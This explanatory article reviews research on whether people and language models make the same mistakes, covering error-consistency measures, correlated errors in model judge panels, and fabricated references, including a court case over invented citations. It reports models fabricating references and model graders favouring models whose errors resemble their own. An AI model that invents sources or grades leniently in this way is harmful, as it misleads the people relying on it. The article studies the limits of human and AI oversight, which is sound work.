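Preference training has probably helped newer models reject most well-known myths. This is compatible with the selection argument, because in the opening example the model makes half as many errors but the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

In the disputed reading experiment, the number of errors that people miss depends heavily on the model's accuracy. The original model was right about 52% of the time before training on Chatbot Arena votes and 50% afterwards. At the measured rates of false acceptance, evaluators would have accepted about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and 35 after. In the corrected version, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. If the rates of false acceptance had been the same as in the original experiment, evaluators would have accepted about 24 before training and 20 after. The model would have misled people less often after training,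 even though they were more likely to accept each wrong answer. These estimates are rough, because Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

A better test would give questions with known answers, including some based on popular misconceptions, to a current model at each stage of its training. One group of people would answer the same questions unaided, and another would review the model's answers with realistic time and sources. If the selection argument is right, preference training should raise the share of the model's errors that unaided people also make. The training would be harmful overall only if reviewers also accepted more wrong answers per 100.

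The reviewers should include people who know the subject better than the raters did. An error that survived training because crowd workers believed it may be obvious to a specialist, but a test that also used crowd workers as reviewers would miss it.

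## How is the overlap between human and model mistakes measured?

Researchers measure overlap by giving people and a model the same items and counting how often both are right or both are wrong. They then subtract the matches expected by chance, given the two accuracies. The most common measure is kappa, which is 0 when the mistakes are independent and 1 when they fall on exactly the same items. Kappa helps show whether two judges struggle with the same things, but it is a poor guide to how many of a model's errors a reviewer would miss, especially if the model is very accurate.

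### Accuracy and raw agreement

You can't tell from two judges' accuracies how many errors they share, as the earlier example of 100 answers showed. How often they match, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, mostly reflects their accuracy when both are usually right. Athreya and Malladi (2026) point out in *More Accurate, Less Human* that two judges who are each right 95% of the time will match on 90.5% of items even if their errors are independent. In the example with 6 joint errors, the model and the reviewer match on only 82 of the 100 answers (76 where both are right and 6 where both are wrong), even though their mistakes are much more closely related than those of the independent judges.

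### Kappa and phi

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure that corrects for this, which they called *error consistency*. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's ratings. The first step is to work out how often two independent judges with accuracies p1 and p2 would match:

expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

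The first term is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. In the example, the model's accuracy is 0.9 and the reviewer's is 0.8, so the expected agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The observed agreement is 0.82. Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest excess possible:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

*Error correlation*, or phi, is the ordinary correlation between the two judges' scores, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their covariance is the share of joint errors minus the share expected if their errors were independent, here 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. Phi is the covariance divided by the product of the judges' standard deviations, or 0.04 / (0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33.

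Athreya and Malladi show that kappa rescales the same covariance:

kappa = 2 × covariance / (1 − expected) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

Both measures depend on whether the two judges tend to fail on the same cases, and they differ only in what they divide by. They give the same number when the judges are equally accurate.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive way to read kappa. If two judges are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.31 is what you would see if one copied the other's result on 31% of items and answered the rest independently. If their accuracies differ, the percentage depends on who copies. By the paper's formula, the 6 joint errors in the example would arise if the model copied the reviewer on 25% of items, or if the reviewer copied the model on 44%. Two judges who find the same items hard will produce the same pattern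 without any copying.

### Different wrong answers

Kappa and phi depend only on whether each answer is right. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and a reviewer names Melbourne, this counts as a joint error, even though the mismatch could alert the reviewer to a problem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, using only questions that both got wrong. If the model and the reviewer in the example give the same wrong answer on 4 of their 6 joint errors, the rate is 67%. On questions with four options, two judges who picked wrong options at random would match a third of the time.

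Kim and colleagues applied this to pairs of models in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when their companies and designs differed.

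Models can easily agree more often than random picking would predict, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some models favour particular positions in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that accounts for how often each model picks each wrong option. On 14 of 46 hard science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet were both wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 10 of those 14 (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. The result for Claude Opus was 6 out of 12, which could be luck.

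The same-wrong-answer rate is incomplete too, because it ignores how many joint errors there are. Two judges with a single joint error could score 100%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of information in a measure called CAPA. It works like kappa but counts a match only when both judges give the same answer, and it can use the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. If the 100 items in the example have four options each, CAPA is 0.34 when the judges give the same wrong answer as each other in all 6 joint errors and 0.12 when they never do, while kappa is 0.31 in both cases.

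### High accuracy hides complete overlap

Kappa can reach 1 only if the two judges are equally accurate. If a model makes 10 errors and a reviewer makes 20 on the same items, at least 10 of the reviewer's errors will be on items the model got right. The next table shows what happens to kappa when a reviewer who is 80% accurate would make all of the model's errors.

| Model's accuracy | Joint errors in 100 items | Kappa | Phi |
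|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

In every row, the reviewer would catch none of the model's errors from their own knowledge, yet kappa falls from 1 to 0.08, which looks like near independence. If the model made no errors, kappa would be 0 whatever the reviewer's accuracy. A low kappa for a very accurate model is therefore not evidence that people can easily spot its remaining errors.

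For human review, a more direct measure is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer would also make. It is 100% in every row of the table and 60% in the example with 6 joint errors, where independent mistakes would give 20%. Because this share depends on how good the reviewer is, it should be reported with the share expected from independent mistakes.

### Small samples and wrong labels

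Joint errors are rare when both judges are good, so a few items can change the result a lot. With the accuracies in the example held fixed, adding or removing one joint error changes kappa by about 0.08. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.54 for those 100 items, a range from almost no overlap to nearly the highest possible. Klein and colleagues find that even with 400 items the interval is about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 items per judge, difficult enough that accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%.

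Mistakes in the answer key can also look like overlap. If the listed answer is wrong, a model and a person who both give the right one will be marked wrong for the same answer. If this explained 2 of the 6 joint errors in the example, correcting the key would raise both accuracies by 2 points and lower kappa from 0.31 to 0.22. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* mentions a question that all four models answered with D, although the key lists B. The models may share a mistake, or the key may be wrong.

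Faulty answer keys don't fully explain shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies rough numerical estimates, on which 15 models tended to be wrong in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%.

A harder problem arises in datasets that treat the answer most people gave as correct. If most of those people hold a misconception, it counts as the right answer, and a model that rejects it is marked wrong.

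### One person or a majority?

Researchers sometimes compare a model's answers with the majority answers of a group because majority answers are less noisy than one person's. If 40% of people get an item wrong, the majority answer is still right, so the comparison shows no joint error even when the model is wrong too. But a hospital or court usually assigns one reviewer to a case, and a reviewer chosen at random would also get that item wrong 40% of the time.

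Athreya and Malladi avoid this by using the share of people who got each item right instead of a majority verdict. They tested whether the choice matters using data from ten people who had identified objects from their outlines. Comparing each person with the average of the other nine gave a mean kappa of 0.487, almost the same as the 0.489 from comparing people in pairs. But individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so an average across people may be far off for a particular reviewer.

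### People and image-recognition models

Geirhos and colleagues developed a measure called error consistency to find out whether image-recognition programs see the way people do. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some of the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

On these pictures, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard program of the time. A program designed to resemble the brain did no better, with a kappa of 0.066 with people, although its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. The two programs' mistakes overlapped far more with each other's than with people's.

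Part of that gap could arise because the people and programs differed in accuracy, which lowers the highest kappa they could reach. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later study with 52 programs and calculated confidence intervals. They confirmed that people were more consistent with one another than with the programs, but found that many of the differences between programs were too small to be reliable.

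For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues created six kinds of artificial distortion that programs were unlikely to have met in training, such as covering a picture with small patches of other pictures. The best program was right 67.5% of the time on average, and the best of 19 people was right 55.2% of the time. Kappa between people and programs ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, though the main text gives the range as 0 to 0.4. The programs' higher accuracy came partly from clues that people don't use. Some programs could still classify pictures in which the patches hid nearly all of the object, probably by using what remained of the background.

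Some of the difference comes from what each judge can see. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the pictures before giving them to a program, which roughly imitates what a person takes in at a glance. The program's kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, not far below the 0.43 between people. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the human average, and closer accuracy also makes a higher kappa possible. Similarly, a reviewer and a language model might make different mistakes simply because one has documents the other lacks.

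Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 80 black silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, who averaged 72%. Only four of these matched the human-to-human kappa of 0.489, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of it.

Athreya and Malladi conclude that accuracy and human-likeness are separate properties and argue that accuracy leaves kappa free to vary, but it does so only within limits. A model that got 95% of the silhouettes right could not have a kappa above about 0.24, even if it failed only on pictures that all ten people got wrong. So some of the most accurate models may have a low kappa because they make too few errors, rather than because their errors are unlike people's.

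The four models that matched the human figure don't show that models in general now recognize pictures the way people do. Silhouettes were already an easier case in 2020, when more accurate programs made more human-like errors on them but not on pictures with conflicting textures. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only 80 pictures.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Someone who can't rely on a single reviewer may add more, or use several models to check one another. If they all make the same mistakes, the extra judges add little. For n judges with an average error correlation of phi between pairs, the *effective number of judges* is:

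n / (1 + (n − 1) × phi)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging the scores of several judges cancels out some of their individual errors, but less so when those errors are correlated. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally stable. In the example, the model and reviewer have a phi of 0.33, so they are equivalent to 2 / 1.33 = 1.5 independent judges.

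*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. The average phi was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

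The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli's figures imply that on 29 of the 51 they all gave the same wrong answer, so someone who checked only items where the models disagreed would have missed these. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

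Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 judges on tasks of this kind. That comparison favours people, because the answer key is the answer most people gave. An error that most people share therefore counts as correct, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong.

Adding more models of the same sort doesn't help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) finds that 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 judges on three similar tasks. Choosing models from different companies may not help either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini.

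A more varied panel can have a higher effective number. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* added five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the added models were less accurate, and a gap in accuracy between two models limits how strongly their errors can correlate. Some of the apparent independence may therefore come from the weaker models' extra mistakes, which make the panel's errors more varied without making its verdicts more reliable.

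Correlated errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for scoring other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues similarly found that models grading written answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

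## Do people and models fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers?

People and models fail on the same questions more often than chance predicts, but usually less often than two models do. When a person and a model both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often pick the same wrong option. The strongest models share few errors with people because they make few errors, but those errors tend to be on questions that people also get wrong.

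### The same wrong answer

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared ten Qwen and Llama models with students on 3,202 four-option school questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students answered each question, and they were right 60.5% of the time on average. When the models were wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. The largest model made about a quarter as many mistakes as the smallest (435 against 1,781), but when it was wrong it chose the students' most common wrong answer only slightly more often (59% against 52%).

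Those figures come from showing the models all four options and having them choose a letter. When the researchers instead scored the text of each option separately, the models chose the students' favourite only 39% to 44% of the time. So the overlap depends partly on comparing the options side by side, as students do.

The researchers also gave each wrong answer an *alignment score*, which is the share of students who chose that option divided by the share who chose the most popular wrong option. Suppose A is correct, and 30% of students choose B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D. A model that answers B scores 1, and one that answers C scores 20/30, or 0.67. The models averaged 0.73 to 0.80 when choosing a letter, but chance scores are also high. Random choice among B, C and D would average 0.72 in this example, and the study's figures imply a chance level of about 0.6 for the whole set. The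 probability a model gave each wrong option correlated only moderately with the share of students who chose it, at 0.28 to 0.37.

A single reviewer may not have picked the favourite wrong answer. Judging from the alignment scores, students who got a question wrong chose the favourite roughly 55% of the time. If a student and the largest model are both wrong and choose independently, they will give the same wrong answer about 43% of the time, compared with about 44% for two students. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a model's wrong choices resemble a student's about as much as another student's do. The study doesn't report whether models and students were wrong on the same questions.

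Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared open-ended answers, using 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians and those of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases. Neither physicians nor models were given a list of options, and the medical vocabulary used to match their answers contains more than 83,000 disorders. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models that were both wrong. The models are now outdated, but a difference between a physician's diagnosis and a model's can alert the physician to a mistake.

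### The same kind of mistake on different puzzles

A model can also make the same kinds of reasoning mistakes as people but on different questions. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers had answers from more than 1,700 online participants on 800 puzzles. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on 400 of these puzzles, and GPT-OSS-120B on the same 400 at three levels of reasoning effort.

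To find out what rule a person or model had followed to reach a wrong answer, the researchers started with a short computer program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model proposed changes to a few lines, and the researchers kept an altered program only if it produced the same wrong grid. They found such a program for 49% of people's wrong answers and 51% to 63% of the models'.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. About a fifth of the human errors that the programs reproduced followed a partial rule like this, and the share for the models ranged from 20% to 40%.

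People and models also both oversimplified. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs that reproduced people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method itself tends to shorten programs, but when the researchers applied it to right answers, the reduction was only 5%. The programs for the models' errors were 12% to 29% shorter than those for right answers, with the largest difference in the least accurate setting.

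The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the changes in the programs. Given one of each from the same puzzle, the classifiers identified them correctly 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 68% to 77% of the time for the two settings that were less accurate than people, but only 57% to 63% for the two that were more accurate, which was not reliably better than guessing. The classifiers used only simple counts of operations, and the comparison covered just 56 puzzles, so a larger, more detailed comparison might still distinguish people's errors from those of strong models.

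Even so, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. On a scale where 1 means that two groups rank the puzzles identically by difficulty, people and each model setting scored 0.30 to 0.34. The model settings scored 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but some of that agreement is expected because three of the four use the same model. A reviewer could therefore correct a model's mistake on one puzzle even if he or she would make the same kind of mistake on another.

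### Soup, stew and paintings

Some questions mislead both people and models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), Studdiford and Lupyan gave short everyday scenarios to 142 people online and to 46 models. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. People and models rarely miss this. But when the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, both often say that the soup gets warmer, although the expected answer is "colder". In another scenario, something is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. It is still north of Ali, but both people and models do worse when it is a painting than when it is Chicago.

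People were right 71% of the time. The model most like them, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time and tended to fail on the same types of question (a correlation of 0.89). Within each type, its results on individual questions matched people's only moderately. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, and resembled people less because they avoided many of the common mistakes.

Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions with a second group of 70 people, who tended to make the same mistakes and sometimes defended them.

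Some online participants may have asked a chatbot for the answers, which would create an artificial overlap. To check for this, Studdiford and Lupyan measured how closely each of the 142 participants resembled the models and tested whether the results formed two groups, one of them suspiciously close to the models. They found no sign of two groups (p = 0.43). The test could miss cheating by a few participants or by nearly all of them, but anyone who had copied from one of the best models would probably have scored well above 71%.

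The answer key is a bigger problem. When the researchers replaced the soup on the table with coffee, 79% of people said that it would get colder, but with stew, fewer than 1% did. When almost everyone gives the "wrong" answer, they may be reading the story differently, since someone who turns on a stove near a stew is presumably about to heat it. Some of these joint errors may be sensible assumptions that people and models share but the key doesn't allow for.

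The researchers also switched off the parts of gemma-4-12b that respond most to details such as whether the object is a painting or a mountain, and its answers became much less like people's. Switching off the parts that respond most to the relation, such as north or south, had less effect. This suggests that the model resembles people because it relies on familiar associations, though nobody can run the same experiment on people.

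### Forecasts that are wrong in the same direction

A forecast can be too high or too low, so comparing people's and models' errors here means comparing their direction and size as well as whether they occur. As with the hospital's drug order, averaging the two answers at least partly cancels out the errors only if they are in opposite directions.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when a person who doesn't know how good a model is can be certain of gaining from it. If the model's forecasts have at least some known minimum connection with the truth, and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, a cautious adjustment towards the model always helps on average. If the errors may be positively correlated, such an adjustment exists only when

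γ < δ × v

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person thinks possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of the variance in the person's own forecasts that is error. If v is 0.2 and δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.1. An accurate forecaster has a small v, and so can tolerate very little covariance between the errors.

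One study compared GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with human forecasters on two sets of predictions. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.22 for the results of 43 survey experiments and 0.96 for ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts.

The second figure looks too high to take at face value. The paper gives average squared errors of 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model. If outcomes count as 0 or 1, answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so both did far worse than a forecaster who knew nothing. This suggests a problem with the data or the scoring, which could itself raise the correlation. Telling the model to argue against the obvious view cut its error to 0.22, which is consistent with such a problem. Surprising events could also raise the correlation, because they make everyone wrong at once even if they reasoned independently.

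Byun and Wilder tried to reduce the overlap by changing the prompt, for instance by asking the model to correct for likely human errors. Only 1 of the 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation (−0.34), which was the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments. Even there, adding the model's forecast reduced the error by only about 6% compared with the adjusted human forecast alone.

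### Where people struggle and models don't

Memory tasks are the clearest case where people and models don't fail alike. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people online and to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat about 7 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. The models were also close to perfect on the other tasks, so they made almost no errors that people could share.

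The researchers had to make the models forget digits before they could compare the models' errors with people's. In one method, they reminded the models that people have limited memory. Of the models' wrong digit sequences, 87% had the right length, compared with 55% of people's. The models typically changed one or two digits in the middle. In the other method, a model could keep only four short notes, and it often left off the end of the sequence.

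Errors also clustered differently. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the reminded models and 94% for those with notes. Both methods imitate forgetting, so these results are little guide to the errors that models make in ordinary use. But both methods often brought the models' scores closer to people's, which shows that a model can have a human-like score without making human-like errors.

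Exam questions show a similar gap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested more than 20 models on four sets of questions that students had taken. These included 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students. Questions that students found hard were often trivial for the models. The models also agreed with one another about difficulty more than they agreed with students.

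Li and colleagues then asked the models to estimate how hard students would find each question. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.41 with the real difficulty on the SAT maths questions and only 0.13 on the medical ones. Asking a model to flag the answers its reviewer is likely to get wrong would therefore not work well, at least in medicine. The models were also barely better than chance at predicting their own mistakes.

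Models also sometimes fail on questions that most people get right. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives the example of a Japanese quiz question with the answer "lantern". Of the people who tried it, 67% were right, but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

### The errors that strong models still make

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested models on 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a lawyer all lead to *advocaat*. Nine native speakers volunteered to try them, so that each puzzle had three human answers, 54% of which were right. None of the three was right on 43 of the puzzles, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of these when allowed to reason at length.

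People's failures clearly don't limit what this model can do, but they may still be related to its remaining errors. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures for puzzles that none, one, two or all three people solved.

| Model | Right on all 200 | Right on the 43 nobody solved | Joint errors per 100 puzzles | Share of the model's errors a person would also make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
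| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 21% | 33 | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 31% | 25 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 72.5% | 8 | 71% |

If the errors were independent, the last column would be 46% in every row, because that is how often people were wrong. As the models improve, joint errors become much rarer but make up a growing share of the models' remaining errors. More than half of Sol's errors were on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved. Kappa for Sol and people is only about 0.12, so it would not show this pattern.

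One likely reason is that people and models both find rare words harder. But these shared errors are less dangerous than they look. One volunteer left 47 of their 78 failed questions blank, and someone who can't think of *advocaat* can still see at once that it fits all three clues. In one run, 13 of Sol's 25 failures were words that fit only two of the clues, so a reviewer could have caught them by trying each clue.

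Physicians and models also miss the same diagnoses more often than chance would predict. The models that Zöller and colleagues tested left the correct diagnosis out of their top five in 34% to 54% of cases. A single physician also missed it in 62% to 70% of those cases, compared with 49% of all cases. Groups of five physicians missed it in 35% to 45% of the cases that a model had missed, so combining physicians' answers caught many more of the models' errors than relying on one physician.

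A newer model gave a more extreme result. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misdiagnosed 4 of 40 rare cases, and most physicians in both groups got those 4 wrong too. The model correctly diagnosed 13 other cases that most physicians in both groups got wrong. The senior group was mostly wrong on 17 of the 40 cases, so if the model's 4 errors were randomly distributed, all of them would fall among those 17 about 3% of the time. Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but a hospital that relied on a typical physician to correct this model would still have had the wrong diagnosis in all 4.

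### What makes the overlap high or low

| Task | People | Same items? | Same wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School questions | Students | Not measured | More than chance |
| Grid puzzles | Online participants | Weakly related | Similar kinds of mistake |
| Everyday scenarios | Online participants | Moderately related, less so for the best models | Only one wrong option |
| Forecasts | Human forecasters | Errors positively correlated | Does not apply |
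| Memory tasks | Online participants | Hardly, as models rarely err | Different when models imitate forgetting |
| Dutch word puzzles | Native-speaking volunteers | More than chance | Not measured |
| Diagnoses | Physicians | More than chance | Less often than between models |

The type of question seems to matter less than the reason it is hard. Medical exam questions and rare diseases both test knowledge. But a student may miss an exam question by forgetting a fact that is in every textbook, which a model trained on those textbooks is likely to know. With a rare disease, a doctor may have seen few cases and a model's training text may contain little about it. Procedures also differ in why they are hard. Repeating 20 digits strains a person's memory but not a model's, while the soup on the table can lead both to the same hasty inference. Overlap is probably highest when people and models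 lack the same information or the same familiar association misleads them.

Some cases may also be hard for people and models alike. Amoei and colleagues cite breast-screening research in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult to diagnose were also difficult for AI, even though the programs analysed images and had not learned from the radiologists' written reasoning.

Only the medical comparisons involve people competent to review the model's work, and the physicians diagnosed the cases themselves before seeing any model's answer. Most of the other participants were students or members of the public. Specialists should make fewer of the errors that models make on school questions, though they may also face harder material. Zöller and colleagues' cases came from a teaching platform, which may have left out routine cases and the hardest ones. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital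 that has published how many errors its unaided clinicians share with the model it uses and how many each makes separately.

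## Why do fabricated citations and details get past experts?

A language model can write a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist by combining a real researcher with a suitable journal and a probable year. Experts who judge references by these signs will often accept it. Looking the paper up would usually expose the problem within a minute, so many of the known failures happen because nobody checked. A real source cited for a claim it doesn't support is harder to catch, because someone has to read it.

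The model and the reviewer share a sense of what is likely, so if both had to judge from memory whether an invented paper exists, both might say yes. They don't share a false belief, as they might with a popular myth, because nobody believed in the paper before the model invented it.

### One fabricated reference

A paper accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cited a nonexistent article on electrical power systems. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) compares the reference with the facts.

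| Part | In the reference | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Mario Paolone and eight others | These nine people did write a paper together |
| Year | 2020 | The year of their paper |
| Title | A benchmark model for power system stability controls | Their paper has a different title |
| Journal | *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems* | Their paper had a different publisher |
| Volume, issue and pages | 35(5), 3627–3635 | All wrong |

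The parts of a fabricated citation fit together because the model generates each one to fit those before it. After the names of nine power engineers, it is likely to write a title about power systems and then a journal on that subject. Training text mentions a given paper's page numbers too rarely for the model to learn them, so it guesses plausible ones, as it does with the little-known birthdays that Kalai and colleagues describe.

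The details that models get right are consistent with this account. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 references in which a model had named a real paper and given a working identifier for it. The journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. The models typically got the first author right and invented the rest, probably because citations repeat the first author's name and often replace the others with "et al."

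Few of these fabrications seem to be copies of earlier ones. Topaz and colleagues tested models on 50 passages that had already appeared in print with a fabricated reference, and the models usually invented a different one. However, Ansari found a fabricated reference in a NeurIPS paper that had appeared earlier in the first version of another paper. A model may have learned it there, or the authors may have copied it themselves.

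### Does expertise help?

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100 references is fabricated, and that 95% of the real ones and 90% of the fabricated ones look right to an expert. A reference that looks right still has about a 1 in 105 chance of being fabricated, so the expert's impression barely changes the odds. Now suppose the expert searches for each paper instead, finding 99% of the real ones and appearing to find 2% of the fabricated ones. A successful search lowers the chance of fabrication to about 1 in 5,000.

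Expertise could even make a reader more likely to accept a fabricated citation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers named in non-existent references, where they could be matched to a real profile, had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. A specialist is more likely than a newcomer to recognise such names and feel reassured.

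However, the same audit found that authors who cited non-existent work had less experience than comparable authors. They had published 62.1% fewer papers on the preprint site arXiv before 2023. Experienced researchers may use models less, or they may know the papers in their area well enough to notice a reference they have never heard of. But general knowledge of a field also makes a fabricated reference look familiar, and none of these studies tested the two effects of knowledge separately.

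### How often models invent references

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones still invent references when they can't search the web.

Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models released between 2023 and 2026 to supply it. In 55.4% of the responses, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four large indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time and fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, with every detail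 correct in 54.6% of its responses.

These rates may be higher than in ordinary use. For 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself fabricated, so the model had no original to recall, although any existing paper it gave would have counted as real. The prompts also asked for complete details, which pushes a model to guess.

Training models to use search tools may lead them to fabricate more references when they don't have those tools. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 on mathematics questions without internet access. The newer models gave far more references, so each answer contained more fabricated ones, even when the fabricated share hadn't risen. The researchers suspect that training with search tools rewards models for citing sources, and that the models keep citing when the tools are missing.

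Searching the web reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web links that ten systems gave as sources. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so the pages probably never existed. In a separate test, when GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could check their own links with a simple program, the share that didn't work fell from between 5% and 16% to under 1%.

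A reference with a working link can still contain errors. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the default version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of 2,736 orthopaedics references (7.1%), but fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail.

### Who caught the fabrications

In the best-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim and filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had invented those too. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own citations was no check, because it could invent a whole decision as easily as its name. The judge ordered the two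 lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

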